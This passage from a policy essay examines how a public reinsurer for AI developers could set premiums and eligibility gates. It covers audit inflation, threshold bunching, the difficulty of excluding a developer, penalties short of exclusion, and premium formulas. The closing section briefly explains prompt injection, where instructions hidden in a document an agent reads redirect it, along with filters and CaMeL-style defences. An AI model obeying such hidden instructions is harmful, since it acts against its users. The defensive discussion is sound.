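The emissions result is less secure than the reporting result. It depends partly on a few plants in the ordinary system with very high readings, and it shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers cap the extremes. Duflo and colleagues argue that the high readings are genuine. They also introduced most of the reforms together, so they can't say how much each one contributed, although reporting improved noticeably when the accuracy bonus began.

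The most useful lesson for AI audits is that it matters who hires the auditor. Under California's SB 813, the developer still chooses its auditor, as plants did in Gujarat's ordinary audit system.

### Eight developers instead of 473 plants

A public reinsurer for advanced AI might have only eight customers, too few for a chart of their scores to show much. Suppose that all eight are as careful as A, with true scores of 69, and that the audit error again has a standard deviation of 5 points. Each developer then has an 18 percent chance of scoring between 60 and 65 in an honest audit. Three or more of the eight would score in that range about 15 percent of the time, so three such scores would not show that auditors had nudged the results. Five or more would do so less than 1 percent of the time, so five looks like good evidence of nudging.

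The reinsurer doesn't know the true scores. If the eight had honestly aimed for 65, five or more of them would land in that range about one time in ten. Collecting scores over several years would help a little, but the developers and the tests would change in the meantime.

Repeat audits work better with small numbers of developers because they don't require a guess about what the scores would have been without a threshold. If each of the two audits has the same 5-point error, chance alone will typically put one developer's two scores about 7 points apart. Averaged over eight developers, that gap falls to about 2.5 points, which is small enough to just about detect inflation of 5 points across the board, but not 2 points.

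The reinsurer could learn more from each pair of audits by comparing them item by item. Duflo and colleagues did something similar, comparing about seven pollutants at each plant. A hundred audit items at eight developers would give 800 comparisons, but these would provide less information than 800 independent ones because an auditor who is generous on one item is probably generous on others.

### Real effort in the wrong place

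Real effort to reach a threshold can still do little good. The American Gas Guzzler Tax rises in steps as a new car's fuel economy falls. The tax is zero for a car rated at 22.5 miles per gallon and $1,000 for one rated just below that. Fuel-economy labels create smaller steps because they round to whole numbers. *Car notches* (Sallee and Slemrod, 2012) provides evidence that car makers respond to both the tax and the labels by adjusting ratings just enough to qualify for better treatment.

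An adjustment like this can produce a real but small fuel saving. Raising a car from 22.4 to 22.5 miles per gallon saves about 2.4 gallons over 12,000 miles. A car maker would spend several hundred dollars on that to avoid a $1,000 tax, but it has no tax reason to spend the same money on a larger improvement that does not reach the next step.

Schools have faced a similar incentive. The No Child Left Behind Act, a federal law that Chicago's schools introduced in 2002, judged schools by how many pupils reached a proficiency standard. A school's result improved if a pupil moved from just below the standard to just above it, but not if a pupil improved and remained far below. *Left Behind by Design* (Neal and Schanzenbach, 2010) examines that law and the district's similar 1996 reform. After both, reading and maths scores rose noticeably among pupils in the middle of the range but not among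 the least academically advantaged. The results suggest that schools shifted their attention as the standard varied between grades and years.

An AI developer that needs a separate certificate for each model would be in much the same position as those schools. It would work hard on a model that scores 55 against a threshold of 60 and leave one that scores 20 alone, even if a point of improvement would prevent just as much damage in the second model.

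### Price bands have thresholds too

A graded premium avoids these problems only if it changes smoothly. If the public reinsurer takes $8 million off the premium for each point of audit grade, which is exactly what the point saves the public, each developer chooses its own best score, 80 for A and 40 for B. A third fictional developer, C, has a yearly cost of 0.075 s² in millions of dollars, between A's and B's, and its best score is about 53.

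Suppose the reinsurer replaces the smooth discount with bands. The premium drops by $160 million at each of the scores 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, so the average discount per point is the same, but scores between thresholds earn no further discount. A stays at 80 and B at 40, because both scores are thresholds. With an exact audit, C has the following options.

| C's score (invented) | Yearly cost, $m | Discount with bands, $m | C's gain, $m |
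|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 120 | 320 | 200 |
| 53 | 211 | 320 | 109 |
| 60 | 270 | 480 | 210 |
| 80 | 480 | 640 | 160 |

C moves up to 60, so all three developers now have scores at the edge of a band. Anyone who saw only the scores would suspect all three of aiming for the bands, although the bands affected only one developer's score.

C's move spends an extra $57 million to save the public an extra $53 million, so the net loss is only about $3 million a year. A greater danger is that the band edges make a single audit point worth far more. A developer at 59 gains $8 million from one more point under the smooth discount but $160 million with bands, and that point may depend on one doubtful item.

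Audit error makes rewards change less abruptly at the band edges. With a standard deviation of 5 points, one more point of true safety earns about $13 million at an edge and about $3.5 million halfway between two edges. C would have to aim for about 64 to have a good chance of reaching the 60 band, which costs too much, so it settles for about 46. This is below its best score, whereas the bands led it to choose a score above its best when the audit was exact.

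### Medicare's four-star threshold

Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers cover about 35 million older and disabled Americans, has used a banded reward for more than a decade. The government rates each insurer's contracts from one to five stars, using about 40 measures such as cancer screening rates and customer service. Bonuses linked to the ratings will cost at least $13.4 billion in 2026, according to *Medicare Will Spend More Than $13 Billion* (2026) by KFF, a health policy research group.

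Insurers get most of the reward for a high rating at four stars. Medicare sets a benchmark, the most it will pay per member, and gives each insurer part of the difference between the benchmark and the insurer's bid. A rating of four stars or more raises the benchmark by 5 percentage points of local spending in traditional Medicare, and by 10 in some urban counties. For example, if a hypothetical contract has 500,000 members in a place where traditional Medicare spends $12,000 per person, reaching four stars raises the benchmark by $600 per member. The insurer receives 65 percent of that increase, or $390 per member, which adds up to $195 million a year if its bid stays the same. At four and a half stars, the insurer's share of the difference rises only from 65 to 70 percent.

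Insurers have enough at stake in their ratings to contest them in court. Humana sued after one of its largest contracts fell from 4.5 stars to 3.5, but by July 2026 the courts had sided with the government. Clover Health won its case, and in response the government agreed to recalculate the 2026 ratings for all plans. It will change only the ratings that go up, so errors in insurers' favor will remain. This one-way correction can raise ratings nationwide without anyone falsifying data.

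The thresholds also move, because every year the government recalculates the scores a contract needs on each measure. Between 2025 and 2026, the number of contracts with at least four stars fell from 261 to 209, which KFF attributes to the new cut-off scores. An insurer can therefore lose its bonus without giving worse care. The government recently dropped several measures, some of them because they no longer distinguished good plans from bad. The change should add $18.6 billion to spending over ten years, partly because more plans will earn the bonus.

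AARP, the advocacy group for older Americans, puts the average 2026 rating at 3.98 stars, just under the bonus threshold of 4, and notes that very few plans have fewer than three. That average is consistent with bunching but doesn't establish it. Ratings come in half stars, and equal numbers of plans at 3.5 and 4.5 would average 4 with none at the threshold.

The bonuses' effect on care is doubtful. Healthcare Brew (2026) reports that several studies found no apparent link between the payments and gains in quality. According to the American Institutes for Research (2026), insurers may keep the extra revenue from a higher benchmark as profit. That is acceptable if the star ratings track good care, because profit is the incentive. But critics say that the ratings include too many measures and that one rating can cover several different plans. If the bonuses don't improve care, the four-star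 threshold is therefore not the only possible cause.

Medicare can study its ratings across a large market. MedPAC (2026), the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, counted 5,492 plan options from 164 organizations in 2025. If that much data still isn't enough to show that Medicare's grades improve quality, a scheme with eight developers is unlikely to produce quick answers.

### When a cluster is good news

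A cluster of scores just above a threshold may be the result the rule was meant to produce. Most building owners meet the fire code and go no further, and few people object. Suppose the first 60 points of an AI audit cover the practices that prevent most disasters, so that each of those points cuts the expected public loss by $8 million and each point above 60 cuts it by only $2 million. The 61st point would cost A about $6 million, more than it would save the public, so A's best score is exactly 60, where the threshold is set.

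Stopping early can do little harm even when further points are worth having. In the original example, when A stops at 60 instead of 80, the loss is only $20 million a year out of a possible $320 million.

At worst, a cluster of scores just above the threshold carries no information, and Gujarat's ordinary audit system came close to this. Auditors passed 93 percent of plants on particulate matter, but the repeat readings suggest that only 41 percent met the limit. Even if every plant that met the limit passed, at most 44 percent of the plants that passed would have met it, compared with 41 percent of all plants. An insurer that gave a discount for a pass would have been rewarding plants that were, at most, slightly more likely than average to meet the limit.

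A chart of audit results can't distinguish these cases. If the repeat readings in Gujarat had also found most plants just under the limit, the same chart would have reflected successful regulation. A reinsurer that sees its developers' scores cluster at 60 should find out whether a second audit gives similar scores, and then whether more points would be worth their cost, before it changes the rules.

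### Remedies

The public reinsurer can make the threshold harder to aim at by publishing its standard but keeping secret which parts it will test and when. Auditors in Gujarat scheduled their visits in advance, so plants could run their filters on the day, whereas the repeat visits came without warning. An AI auditor could likewise draw its test items at random from a large pool.

However, random tests add error. If a developer has 60 percent of the practices in a large pool and the auditor checks 50 at random, the result will typically be off by about 7 points, which is more than the 5-point error that drove B out of the scheme. Checking 200 items would cut the error to about 3.5 points but take roughly four times the work. The pool also needs constant replacement, because items are no longer secret once a developer has seen them.

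Another remedy, possible for a graded premium but not for a pass-fail gate, is to make the steps smaller or remove them. C-SAIL, a research centre that studies school standards, recommends that states judge schools with an index that has as many categories as possible. Finer premium categories would shrink the reward for crossing each threshold, but they would also treat small differences in the grade as meaningful. A smooth discount would remove the thresholds, but developers would still gain by inflating their grades. Five extra points would be worth $40 million at every score, and because all scores would rise together, the inflation wouldn't appear as a spike on a chart.

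A developer that expects the reinsurer to reward improvement will want to start from a low score, much as a developer that fears a rising threshold will hold its score down. Rewarding improvement would also give a weak developer that improves an advantage over a strong one with little left to fix.

Re-audits counter nudging directly, and a small re-audit budget is best spent on scores just above a threshold, where a nudge brings the largest gain. But if the reinsurer re-audits only scores from 60 to 65, a dishonest developer will arrange to score 66. The reinsurer should therefore choose some re-audits at random from the whole range, as was done for the repeat readings in Gujarat.

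The reinsurer also has to be fair to honest developers near the threshold. If it re-audits only those that pass, and drops any that fail the second time, it raises the standard without announcing it. It would be fairer to re-audit developers just below the threshold as well and to average each developer's two scores.

The second auditor should not know the first score and should never have the developer as a client. The colleges that repeated the readings in Gujarat met the second condition, because the rules barred them from auditing those plants. AI has far fewer qualified auditors, and they spend much of their time learning how a particular developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest that where this learning is expensive, regulators might assign an auditor to a client for longer than a year. That seems sensible for AI too, provided the reinsurer chooses the auditor and pays the fee from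 a common fund.

Cost should not prevent these reforms. Duflo and colleagues estimate that theirs cost about $1,300 per plant and, tentatively, brought benefits of $7,300. A second AI audit would cost much more, but even several million dollars would be small beside a $160 million step in the premium. Accuracy bonuses may be harder to copy, because the Gujarat scheme ranked auditors against each other, which means little with only four or five auditors. The reinsurer could instead pay each auditor according to the gap between its scores and the repeat audits. With better measurement, the reinsurer will also confirm that some developers deserve a 59, and will then have to refuse them cover.

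## The political cost of shutting a developer out

Even with honest audits, a public reinsurer may find it hard to turn a developer away. The reinsurer wants developers to believe a threat that it will not want to carry out, which economists call a commitment problem. The problem develops in steps:

1. A gate makes a developer take care only if the developer believes it will lose public cover for failing.
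2. Losing cover doesn't stop a developer from operating, unless another law does, so its models can still cause a catastrophe.
3. The victims will need compensation, and a developer without insurance can't pay them billions of dollars.
4. The government will come under great pressure to pay the victims, and perhaps to keep the developer in business if hospitals, banks or the armed forces depend on it.
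5. The developer can foresee all this. If it expects public money whether or not it passes, it has little reason to spend money on passing, and the government collects no premium for a risk it bears anyway.

Trout calls the result charity hazard, a form of moral hazard that arises when a firm expects help it hasn't paid for. Besides a bailout, a government can help by sending its own emergency teams to contain the damage, paying relief to victims, or giving the company cheap loans and contracts afterwards.

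Charity hazard can arise in AI only if the possible disaster is large enough to force an emergency response and the industry looks too important to lose. Trout thinks the first condition is already met, because nobody can yet rule out AI agents disabling critical infrastructure. He thinks the second is increasingly met, because administrations of both parties are coming to treat AI as vital to national security and the economy.

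The weakest step in the argument is from paying the victims to sparing the developer. A government could compensate the victims, take the company's assets and leave its shareholders with nothing. A developer that expects this has no reason to be less careful. Trout briefly examined the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill and found that the companies responsible relied on the government's emergency response but received little other help.

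Trout also notes that a government that turns against an industry after a disaster is less likely to bail it out. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for several years, but it also rescued the plant's owner, TEPCO. In 2012 the government put a trillion yen into the company and took control of it, while TEPCO still had to compensate evacuees and supply Tokyo with electricity. TEPCO's shareholders lost most of their money, so a careless company would not hope for even this kind of rescue.

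### What the hope of a rescue does to a gate

Two fictional developers, A and B, illustrate how strongly a developer must expect a rescue before a gate stops working. With an exact audit and a threshold of 60, passing costs A $180 million a year and B $360 million. Suppose the cover is worth $500 million and the premium is $100 million, which leaves a net value of $400 million. Suppose also that a developer without cover has some chance of a free rescue that would be just as good as the cover.

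| Chance of a free rescue (invented) | What passing adds, $m a year | Who reaches 60 | Net gain, $m a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 400 | A and B | 420 |
| 20% | 300 | A only | 300 |
| 50% | 150 | Neither | 0 |
| 80% | 0 | Neither | 0 |

A 20 percent chance of rescue is worth $100 million a year to a developer that fails the gate, so passing adds only $300 million. Passing would cost B $360 million, so it stays out. B saves that money, but the public, as taxpayers or as victims, bears $480 million a year more in expected losses. The scheme's net gain therefore falls from $420 million to $300 million, and the reinsurer also loses B's premium.

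Developer B leaves once it thinks the chance of rescue is above 8 percent. Developer A stays until the chance passes 44 percent, because safety costs it less. At 80 percent, neither would gain by buying cover, even without a gate. These figures would be less alarming for a rescue like TEPCO's, because it would be worth far less to the company's owners.

The reinsurer itself is most tempted to give way just after an audit. Suppose B has worked its way up to 59. Those 59 points cut expected public losses by $472 million a year, and B will have no reason to maintain them if it loses its cover, so a waiver looks much better than exclusion. But once the reinsurer grants a waiver at 59, developers will aim for 59, and it will soon face the same choice at 58.

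### Which developers could a government exclude?

Excluding a developer is harder when only a few companies supply a product, as with the three dominant foundation-model providers that Trout and colleagues describe. Suppose each of the three has 27 percent of deployments, and one loses its cover and then its customers, who move evenly to the other two. Each of those two would then have about 40 percent, so a defect in its model would affect about 50 percent more firms than before. Excluding an unsafe developer would therefore increase the worst loss that any one model could cause. It could still be worthwhile if the excluded developer was much more dangerous than the others.

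The share of deployments is also a poor guide to how fast customers could switch. A firm that already uses two providers might move in a day, while one that has built its products around a single model might need months. A reinsurer that knew which customers could switch quickly could better estimate the political consequences of excluding a developer.

American leaders have also said publicly that they don't want to hold these companies back. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) describes the Trump administration's approach to export limits on AI models as loudly "hands off". In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced it would rescind a Biden-era AI export rule, which it said "would have stifled American innovation". A June 2026 executive order credited the industry's growth to cutting back bureaucratic constraints on developers.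 After such statements, a leading developer would probably doubt that the government would endanger its business over one missing audit point.

A small developer has more reason than a large one to believe the threat of exclusion, because few customers would miss it and no minister would need its products. A gate that in practice binds only small developers would leave the largest risks unchecked and protect the biggest companies from competition.

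### Exclusion as a punishment

In 2026 the same administration was willing to shut out a leading developer, though not over an audit. CSIS correctly notes that the administration used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, but doesn't mention that the controls lasted only briefly.

On June 12 the government barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using the two models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company had to turn the models off for every customer to comply. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reported that the government acted after Amazon told it of a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method had exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. The company had an interest in saying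 so, and the government did not publish its order or its evidence.

The Commerce Department let selected organizations use Mythos again two weeks later, and lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after 18 days. Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic had meanwhile agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on standards and the release of future models, and report malicious activity. This was close to an improvised gate whose conditions the two sides negotiated only after the exclusion.

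Just Security found it unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic. Some observers suspected a link to the company's dispute with the Pentagon. The reported flaw in Fable's safeguards could also explain the decision, and the White House also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a few approved partners. The evidence doesn't settle the government's motive, and suspicion is hard to dispel when an order is unpublished, even if the order is justified.

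The Pentagon dispute is better documented because it reached the courts. Anthropic had refused to drop limits on the use of its model, Claude, because it feared that the military would use the model for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Early in 2026 the government declared the company a supply chain risk under two separate laws, which let it bar defence contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a summary by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that a federal court in California found one designation invalid in August, calling it an unconstitutional act of retaliation against Anthropic for speaking out, and that the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld the other in September by two votes to one.

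ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions, but held that the designation depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The conduct at issue was building restrictions into its model, for which a safety auditor might well award points.

The Pentagon was choosing a supplier, however, and a customer should be freer to refuse a product than a public reinsurer is to refuse cover. The case is also unfinished, because Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear it. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reported on November 18 that the government had opposed the request. Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, wrote that the court would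 probably agree to it.

Governments have also used insurance for political ends. CSIS describes how in 2012 the United States and its European allies denied tankers carrying Iranian oil the liability insurance that nearly all major oil ports require. The ships could not unload, and Iran's exports collapsed. If the law required AI developers to carry insurance, whoever ran the eligibility gate would have similar power over them.

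A statute could limit that power by requiring a published reason for every refusal. Just Security suggests that the Commerce Department could have ended the speculation by publishing the nature of the threat, the steps needed to remove it and the likelihood that other models had the same weakness. A reinsurance law could require the same disclosures, a common test for all developers and a right of appeal. An official who covered a developer with an audit score of 65 and refused one with 75 would then have to justify the decision to a judge. Such rules would also delay the exclusion of a developer whose model really was dangerous, so the reinsurer would probably need an emergency power to suspend cover, with each suspension expiring after a few weeks unless a court renewed it.

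An official could also abuse a graded premium by overcharging a disfavoured developer. But the developer would keep its cover while it appealed, and a court could order a refund.

### Nursing homes with one penalty

For about two decades after Medicare and Medicaid, the US public health programmes for older and poorer people, began in 1965, almost the only penalty officials could impose on a bad nursing home was to exclude it by terminating its contract, which ended its public payments. In 1980 Congress allowed them to stop payments for new residents instead, but the rules putting this into effect were not ready until 1986.

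Officials rarely ended a home's contract. Many residents relied on public money, so losing the contract would have forced them to move, which can be dangerous for frail people, and nearby homes might have had no free beds. A home under threat could also correct its faults before the deadline, keep its contract and let the faults return. In 1987 the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, reported that 41 percent of skilled nursing facilities had failed at least one important health or safety requirement in three inspections in a row.

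Congress responded with the Nursing Home Reform Act of December 1987, which let regulators fine a home up to $10,000 a day, put in a temporary manager or send in a monitor. These measures allowed them to act against a home without moving its residents, although the enforcement rules took effect only in July 1995.

The new penalties did not solve the problem. In 1999 the same auditor reported that more than a quarter of homes had faults that had harmed residents or put them at risk of death or serious injury. About 40 percent of those homes had equally serious faults at a later inspection. In 2007 it reviewed a group of homes with histories of serious harm and found typical daily fines of $350 to $500, in a category where regulators could charge up to $3,000. Regulators who hesitate to close a home may also hesitate to fine it heavily. These findings don't show that the reform failed, because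 nobody knows how the homes would have performed without it.

An AI eligibility gate would put the public reinsurer in much the same position as the nursing home inspectors, because a developer's customers, like the residents, would have few alternatives. The reinsurer should therefore expect developers to fix their faults just before a deadline, and should count how often the same fault returns.

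### Flood premiums that rose and fell

Prices that follow risk can cause political trouble too. For decades the federal flood insurance programme charged about a fifth of its policyholders less than their risk warranted. By 2012 it owed the Treasury more than $17 billion, mostly because of Hurricane Katrina. That July Congress passed the Biggert-Waters Act, which raised premiums on second homes, businesses and repeatedly flooded properties by 25 percent a year until they matched the risk. The new owner of a subsidized house would pay the full rate at once. The act also began to phase out older, lower rates for houses that new flood maps had placed in more dangerous zones.

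Homeowners protested that they could neither afford the new premiums nor sell their houses. In March 2014, 20 months after the first act, Congress passed the Homeowner Flood Insurance Affordability Act. It ended the move to the full rate when a house was sold, restored the older rates for remapped houses, ordered refunds and capped most households' increases at 18 percent a year. It kept the 25 percent increases for second homes and businesses. Maxine Waters, one of the two members of Congress the first act was named for, helped lead the effort to undo much of it.

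The programme began pricing each house's risk more precisely in 2021, but the 18 percent cap still applies, so some households will take many years to reach their full price. Trout notes that the programme's pricing troubles would probably have reduced people's care more if not for quirks of human psychology. An AI company with a finance department might respond more closely to a price that is too low.

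Still, a reduced discount usually produces some gain, while a gate that the reinsurer waives for everyone produces none. A smooth discount of $8 million for each audit point brings A and B to their best scores, for a total net gain of $480 million a year. If lobbying halved the discount to $4 million a point, A would drop from 80 to 40 and B from 40 to 20, but the net gain would still be $360 million, three-quarters of the original, because the points that the developers give up are those that cost them the most.

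### Penalties short of exclusion

Nursing home inspectors needed penalties they could use without harming residents. A public reinsurer can choose among several penalties, which differ in whether accident victims would still be covered.

| Response to a failed audit | Are victims still covered? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Probation | Yes | The reinsurer may keep extending it |
| Higher retention | Only if the developer can pay the extra | It does little to limit the size of a disaster |
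| Lower limit | Not for the largest losses | The government will probably pay the rest |
| Surcharge | Yes, while the developer stays in the scheme | The developer may leave |
| Repayment after a loss | Yes | The developer may be bankrupt |
| Mandatory participation | Yes | It needs a penalty for refusing to join |

Probation keeps the cover in force for a fixed period while the developer corrects its faults. It suits a developer that has slipped to 55 because its head of security left. It would do little for B, which would have to spend $360 million every year to stay at 60. The reinsurer could bar a developer on probation from releasing new models, which would put pressure on the company without cutting off existing customers. The law could set the length of probation in advance to stop it from becoming permanent, much as the law requires bank supervisors to act when a bank's capital falls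 below set levels.

A higher retention can leave victims without full compensation. Suppose it rises from $500 million to $2 billion and the developer can pay only $1 billion. Victims of a large accident would then be owed another $1 billion, unless the reinsurer paid them first and sought repayment from the developer later. The reinsurer could also require the developer to set the money aside in advance.

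Lowering a developer's coverage limit is the least attractive choice. If the reinsurer cut the limit from $50 billion to $10 billion and the developer then caused a $30 billion disaster, $20 billion of losses would be uncovered. The government would face the same pressure to pay that $20 billion, the part of the loss that matters most, as if it had excluded the developer.

Surcharges do better than exclusion in the example. Suppose cover is worth $300 million to B, as it is when the chance of rescue is 20 percent, and a developer scoring below 60 pays an extra $6 million for each missing point. A still raises its score to 60. B chooses a score of 30, which costs it $90 million in effort and $180 million in surcharges, less than the cover is worth. B's 30 points save the public $240 million, a net gain of $150 million after the cost of effort, which brings the total net gain to $450 million.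 The total would have been $300 million with B excluded, and only $420 million even if B had reached 60.

A larger surcharge would be better if B had to join. At $8 million a point, B would aim for its best score of 40 and contribute a net gain of $160 million. But effort and surcharge would together cost B $320 million, so it would leave a voluntary scheme.

With repayment after a loss, the reinsurer compensates the victims and then bills the developer or the whole industry. The American terrorism programme charges insurers only after an event. Trout doubts that a distant bill changes behaviour much. American nuclear operators have shared the cost of major accidents since 1975, but they set up a mutual insurer and an effective body to police each other only after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. They also began paying premiums in advance at that point. The accident itself may have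 frightened them into acting, so the case is only weak evidence for charging early.

Mandatory participation removes the threat of exclusion. Under the compulsory scheme Trout proposed in 2024, a dangerous developer would pay a higher fee, and its victims would still have cover. The fee scale would stay fixed between surveys, which might give lobbyists fewer chances to get it changed, although Congress could still change it by law, as it did with flood premiums.

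A compulsory scheme still has to deal with a developer that refuses to pay or ignores the scheme's safety conditions, and shutting the company down would bring back most of the political costs of exclusion. Other industries have put pressure on management instead. According to Trout, the nuclear industry's self-regulator once got a plant owner's chief executive and chief operating officer dismissed by leaking damaging information to the federal regulator. Congress let nursing home inspectors appoint temporary managers. The government could also collect an unpaid AI premium like an unpaid tax, with interest, while the cover stayed in force.

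## How audit findings become a premium

The public reinsurer has to take several steps to turn an audit report into a premium that rewards safety, and each step can weaken that reward. Private insurers have long done something similar for factories and shops, called schedule rating. They inspect the business, compare it with a written schedule of good and bad features, and adjust the premium to match. They also use experience rating, which bases the adjustment on the customer's past losses instead, but that would be of little use to a public reinsurer while no AI developer has caused a catastrophe.

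### From an audit report to a bill

The auditor first records findings, for example that former employees can still reach the model weights, or that a monitoring system missed two of ten staged attacks. Trout and colleagues would also have insurers ask who manages AI risk at the company, how well those people understand it and what powers they have. They suggest auditing in two rounds with time for repairs in between, so that a company pays more only for faults it fails to fix. They would charge companies less for giving testers deeper access.

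The reinsurer then weights the findings and adds them up. In this invented example, each area gets a score from 0 to 100.

| Area (invented) | Weight | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security of model weights | 30% | 90 | 50 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 25% | 80 | 40 |
| Monitoring of models in use | 20% | 75 | 30 |
| Incident response | 15% | 80 | 40 |
| Management and staffing | 10% | 60 | 30 |
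| Audit grade | 100% | 80 | 40 |

The weights matter because developers will spend where each dollar earns the largest discount. Suppose one practice costs $15 million and cuts expected losses by $20 million, while another costs $4 million and cuts them by $5 million. If the schedule gives a $10 million discount for each, the developer will adopt only the second, although the first would bring five times the net gain.

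In older kinds of insurance, claims data help set the weights. Trout's 2024 proposal for a fee on training runs relies instead on a regular survey of experts, and a reinsurer could use the same method for audit weights. The survey uses a scoring rule called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an estimate and predicts what the others will answer, and experts earn more when their answers are more common than the group predicted. If enough of the others are honest, an expert earns the most by being honest too. Developers would also take part, but they gain from low estimates, so the agency could ignore a developer's own answers when it calculates that developer's fee.

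The next step is to set a base rate for exposure, meaning how much damage the developer's models could do if something went wrong. Trout's fee is based on the computing power used in the training run, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. For ordinary AI insurance, Trout and colleagues prefer to measure use directly, for instance by the volume of text a customer's models process, much as some car insurers track driving. They consider revenue a crude substitute.

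A base rate can do some good even without an audit grade. The scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff think insurers will struggle to tell one AI company's safety from another's. Trout replies in a 2025 paper that a premium based only on scale and sector would still make a developer hesitate to deploy its models more widely, even if it did nothing to make each deployment safer.

Finally, the reinsurer converts the grade into a multiplier and applies it to the base premium. Suppose A and B each have an annual base premium of $800 million, and each would cost the public layer $1.2 billion in expected annual losses if it made no extra effort. A grade of 50 gives a multiplier of 1. Each point above 50 lowers the multiplier by 0.01, and each point below raises it by 0.01. A's grade of 80 gives a multiplier of 0.70 and a bill of $560 million. B's grade of 40 gives 1.10 and a bill of $880 million.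 Each grade point removes $8 million from the original $1.2 billion, so both bills equal the expected losses that remain.

### What the slope does

The premium slope is how much the premium falls for each additional point of audit grade, here $8 million. A developer adds points as long as the next one costs less than that. The next point costs $8 million when developer A reaches 80 and when developer B reaches 40, so they stop at those scores, which are the best for society. The reinsurer doesn't need to know either company's costs to get this result.

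If the reinsurer gets the slope wrong, both developers choose the wrong scores. The table uses the same invented costs as before and assumes both developers stay in the scheme.

| Premium slope, $m a point | A's score | B's score | Net gain, $m a year | Share of the best possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 113 | 23% |
| 2 | 20 | 10 | 210 | 44% |
| 4 | 40 | 20 | 360 | 75% |
| 8 | 80 | 40 | 480 | 100% |
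| 12 | 100 | 60 | 420 | 88% |

With an exact audit, a pass-fail gate at a score of 60 produced a net gain of $420 million. A graded premium beats that if its slope is between about $5.2 million and $12 million per audit point. Setting the slope at one-eighth of the right value loses more than three-quarters of the possible gain.

Random audit errors also do less harm under a graded premium than at a gate. A 5-point error changes the premium by $40 million, but the errors cancel out over time, and each point of real improvement still saves $8 million on average. A and B would make the same choices as before unless they strongly dislike unpredictable premiums.

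The slope determines how much care developers take, but whether they join depends on the whole bill. In the earlier example, public cover was worth $500 million a year to each developer before the premium, so neither A nor B would volunteer to pay the bills above. To keep B in a voluntary scheme, the reinsurer would have to cut B's bill by $540 million, to $340 million. The same cut would reduce A's bill to $20 million, and taxpayers would have to meet the other $1,080 million of expected losses. That is still much less than the $2.4 billion a year that the public would bear, as taxpayers or as victims, if neither developer joined or made an effort. If the law made participation compulsory, the reinsurer could charge the full price.

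### Caps and rebalancing

American states usually cap the discounts and surcharges that an insurer can apply under schedule rating, commonly at 25 percent of the premium in either direction, though some states allow 40 percent or more. Regulators worry that an underwriter's judgment can hide favouritism, and insurers competing for business have sometimes given discounts that no inspection justified. A public reinsurer would have no competitors, but its customers would lobby it, so it would probably have caps too.

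A 25 percent cap on discounts and surcharges would keep every premium in the example between $600 million and $1 billion. The discount cap would have little effect. A would stop at a grade of 75, where it reaches the lowest premium, and the net gain would fall by only about $1 million. The surcharge cap would eliminate B's net gain of $160 million, because B would no longer spend anything on safety. At its best grade of 40, B pays $880 million in premium and $160 million for safety, a total of $1,040 million, which is more than the $1 billion maximum premium it would pay if it did nothing. B would spend on safety only if surcharges could exceed 30 percent.

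The reinsurer also has to check that its total income still covers its expected costs and, if necessary, multiply every bill by the same factor. Suppose generous auditors raise both grades by 10 points although neither developer has become safer. The two bills together fall from $1,440 million to $1,280 million, but expected losses remain at $1,440 million. The reinsurer then raises both bills by 12.5 percent, to $540 million for A and $900 million for B. This restores the total, but A now pays $20 million less than before the grades rose, and B pays $20 million more.

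Rebalancing can weaken the incentive to improve if there are only a few developers. Suppose the reinsurer fixes its total income in advance and eight developers start with equal bills. When one of them improves, the reinsurer raises every bill a little to make up the difference, including that developer's own. An audit point that should cut its bill by $8 million then cuts it by $7 million, or by only $4 million if there are two developers. The reinsurer can avoid this by lowering its income target whenever improvements reduce expected losses.

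### A formula for private AI insurance

Trout and colleagues include a pricing formula for ordinary AI insurance in their July 2026 report:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system specifications × sector × accumulation loading) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

Severity is the cost of an incident, probability is the chance of one per unit of use, and exposure is the amount of use. Their product is the expected loss. The next two factors adjust for the system's design and safeguards and for the industry that uses it, respectively. The accumulation loading is an extra charge for the chance that one cause produces claims from many customers at once.

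As an invented example, suppose an AI agent makes one $200,000 error in every million tasks and handles 5 million tasks a year, so its expected annual loss is $1 million. Its premium is adjusted by a factor of 0.8 for good safeguards, 1.2 for a risky sector and 1.25 for accumulation, which multiply to 1.2. With a profit margin of 20 percent of the premium, the premium is $1.5 million. Without the discount for safeguards, it would be $1.875 million.

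Because there are few past claims, Trout and colleagues propose estimating much of the expected loss from tests. The insurer would use red teaming, in which testers try to break a system, to estimate how bad a failure could be, and performance evaluations, which run the system on realistic tasks, to estimate how often it fails. The insurer would have to avoid rewarding the same safeguard twice. For example, a filter against prompt injection, in which instructions are hidden in a document that an agent reads, will already have lowered the failure rate in the tests, so a further discount for having the filter would make the premium too low.

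Trout and colleagues also want the discount to depend on how well a safeguard works. Some defences against prompt injection try to spot suspicious text, but a clever attacker can get around them. Others, such as CaMeL, keep the user's instructions separate from untrusted data, which gives a firmer guarantee. Cyber insurers already discount premiums by up to 25 percent for good security.

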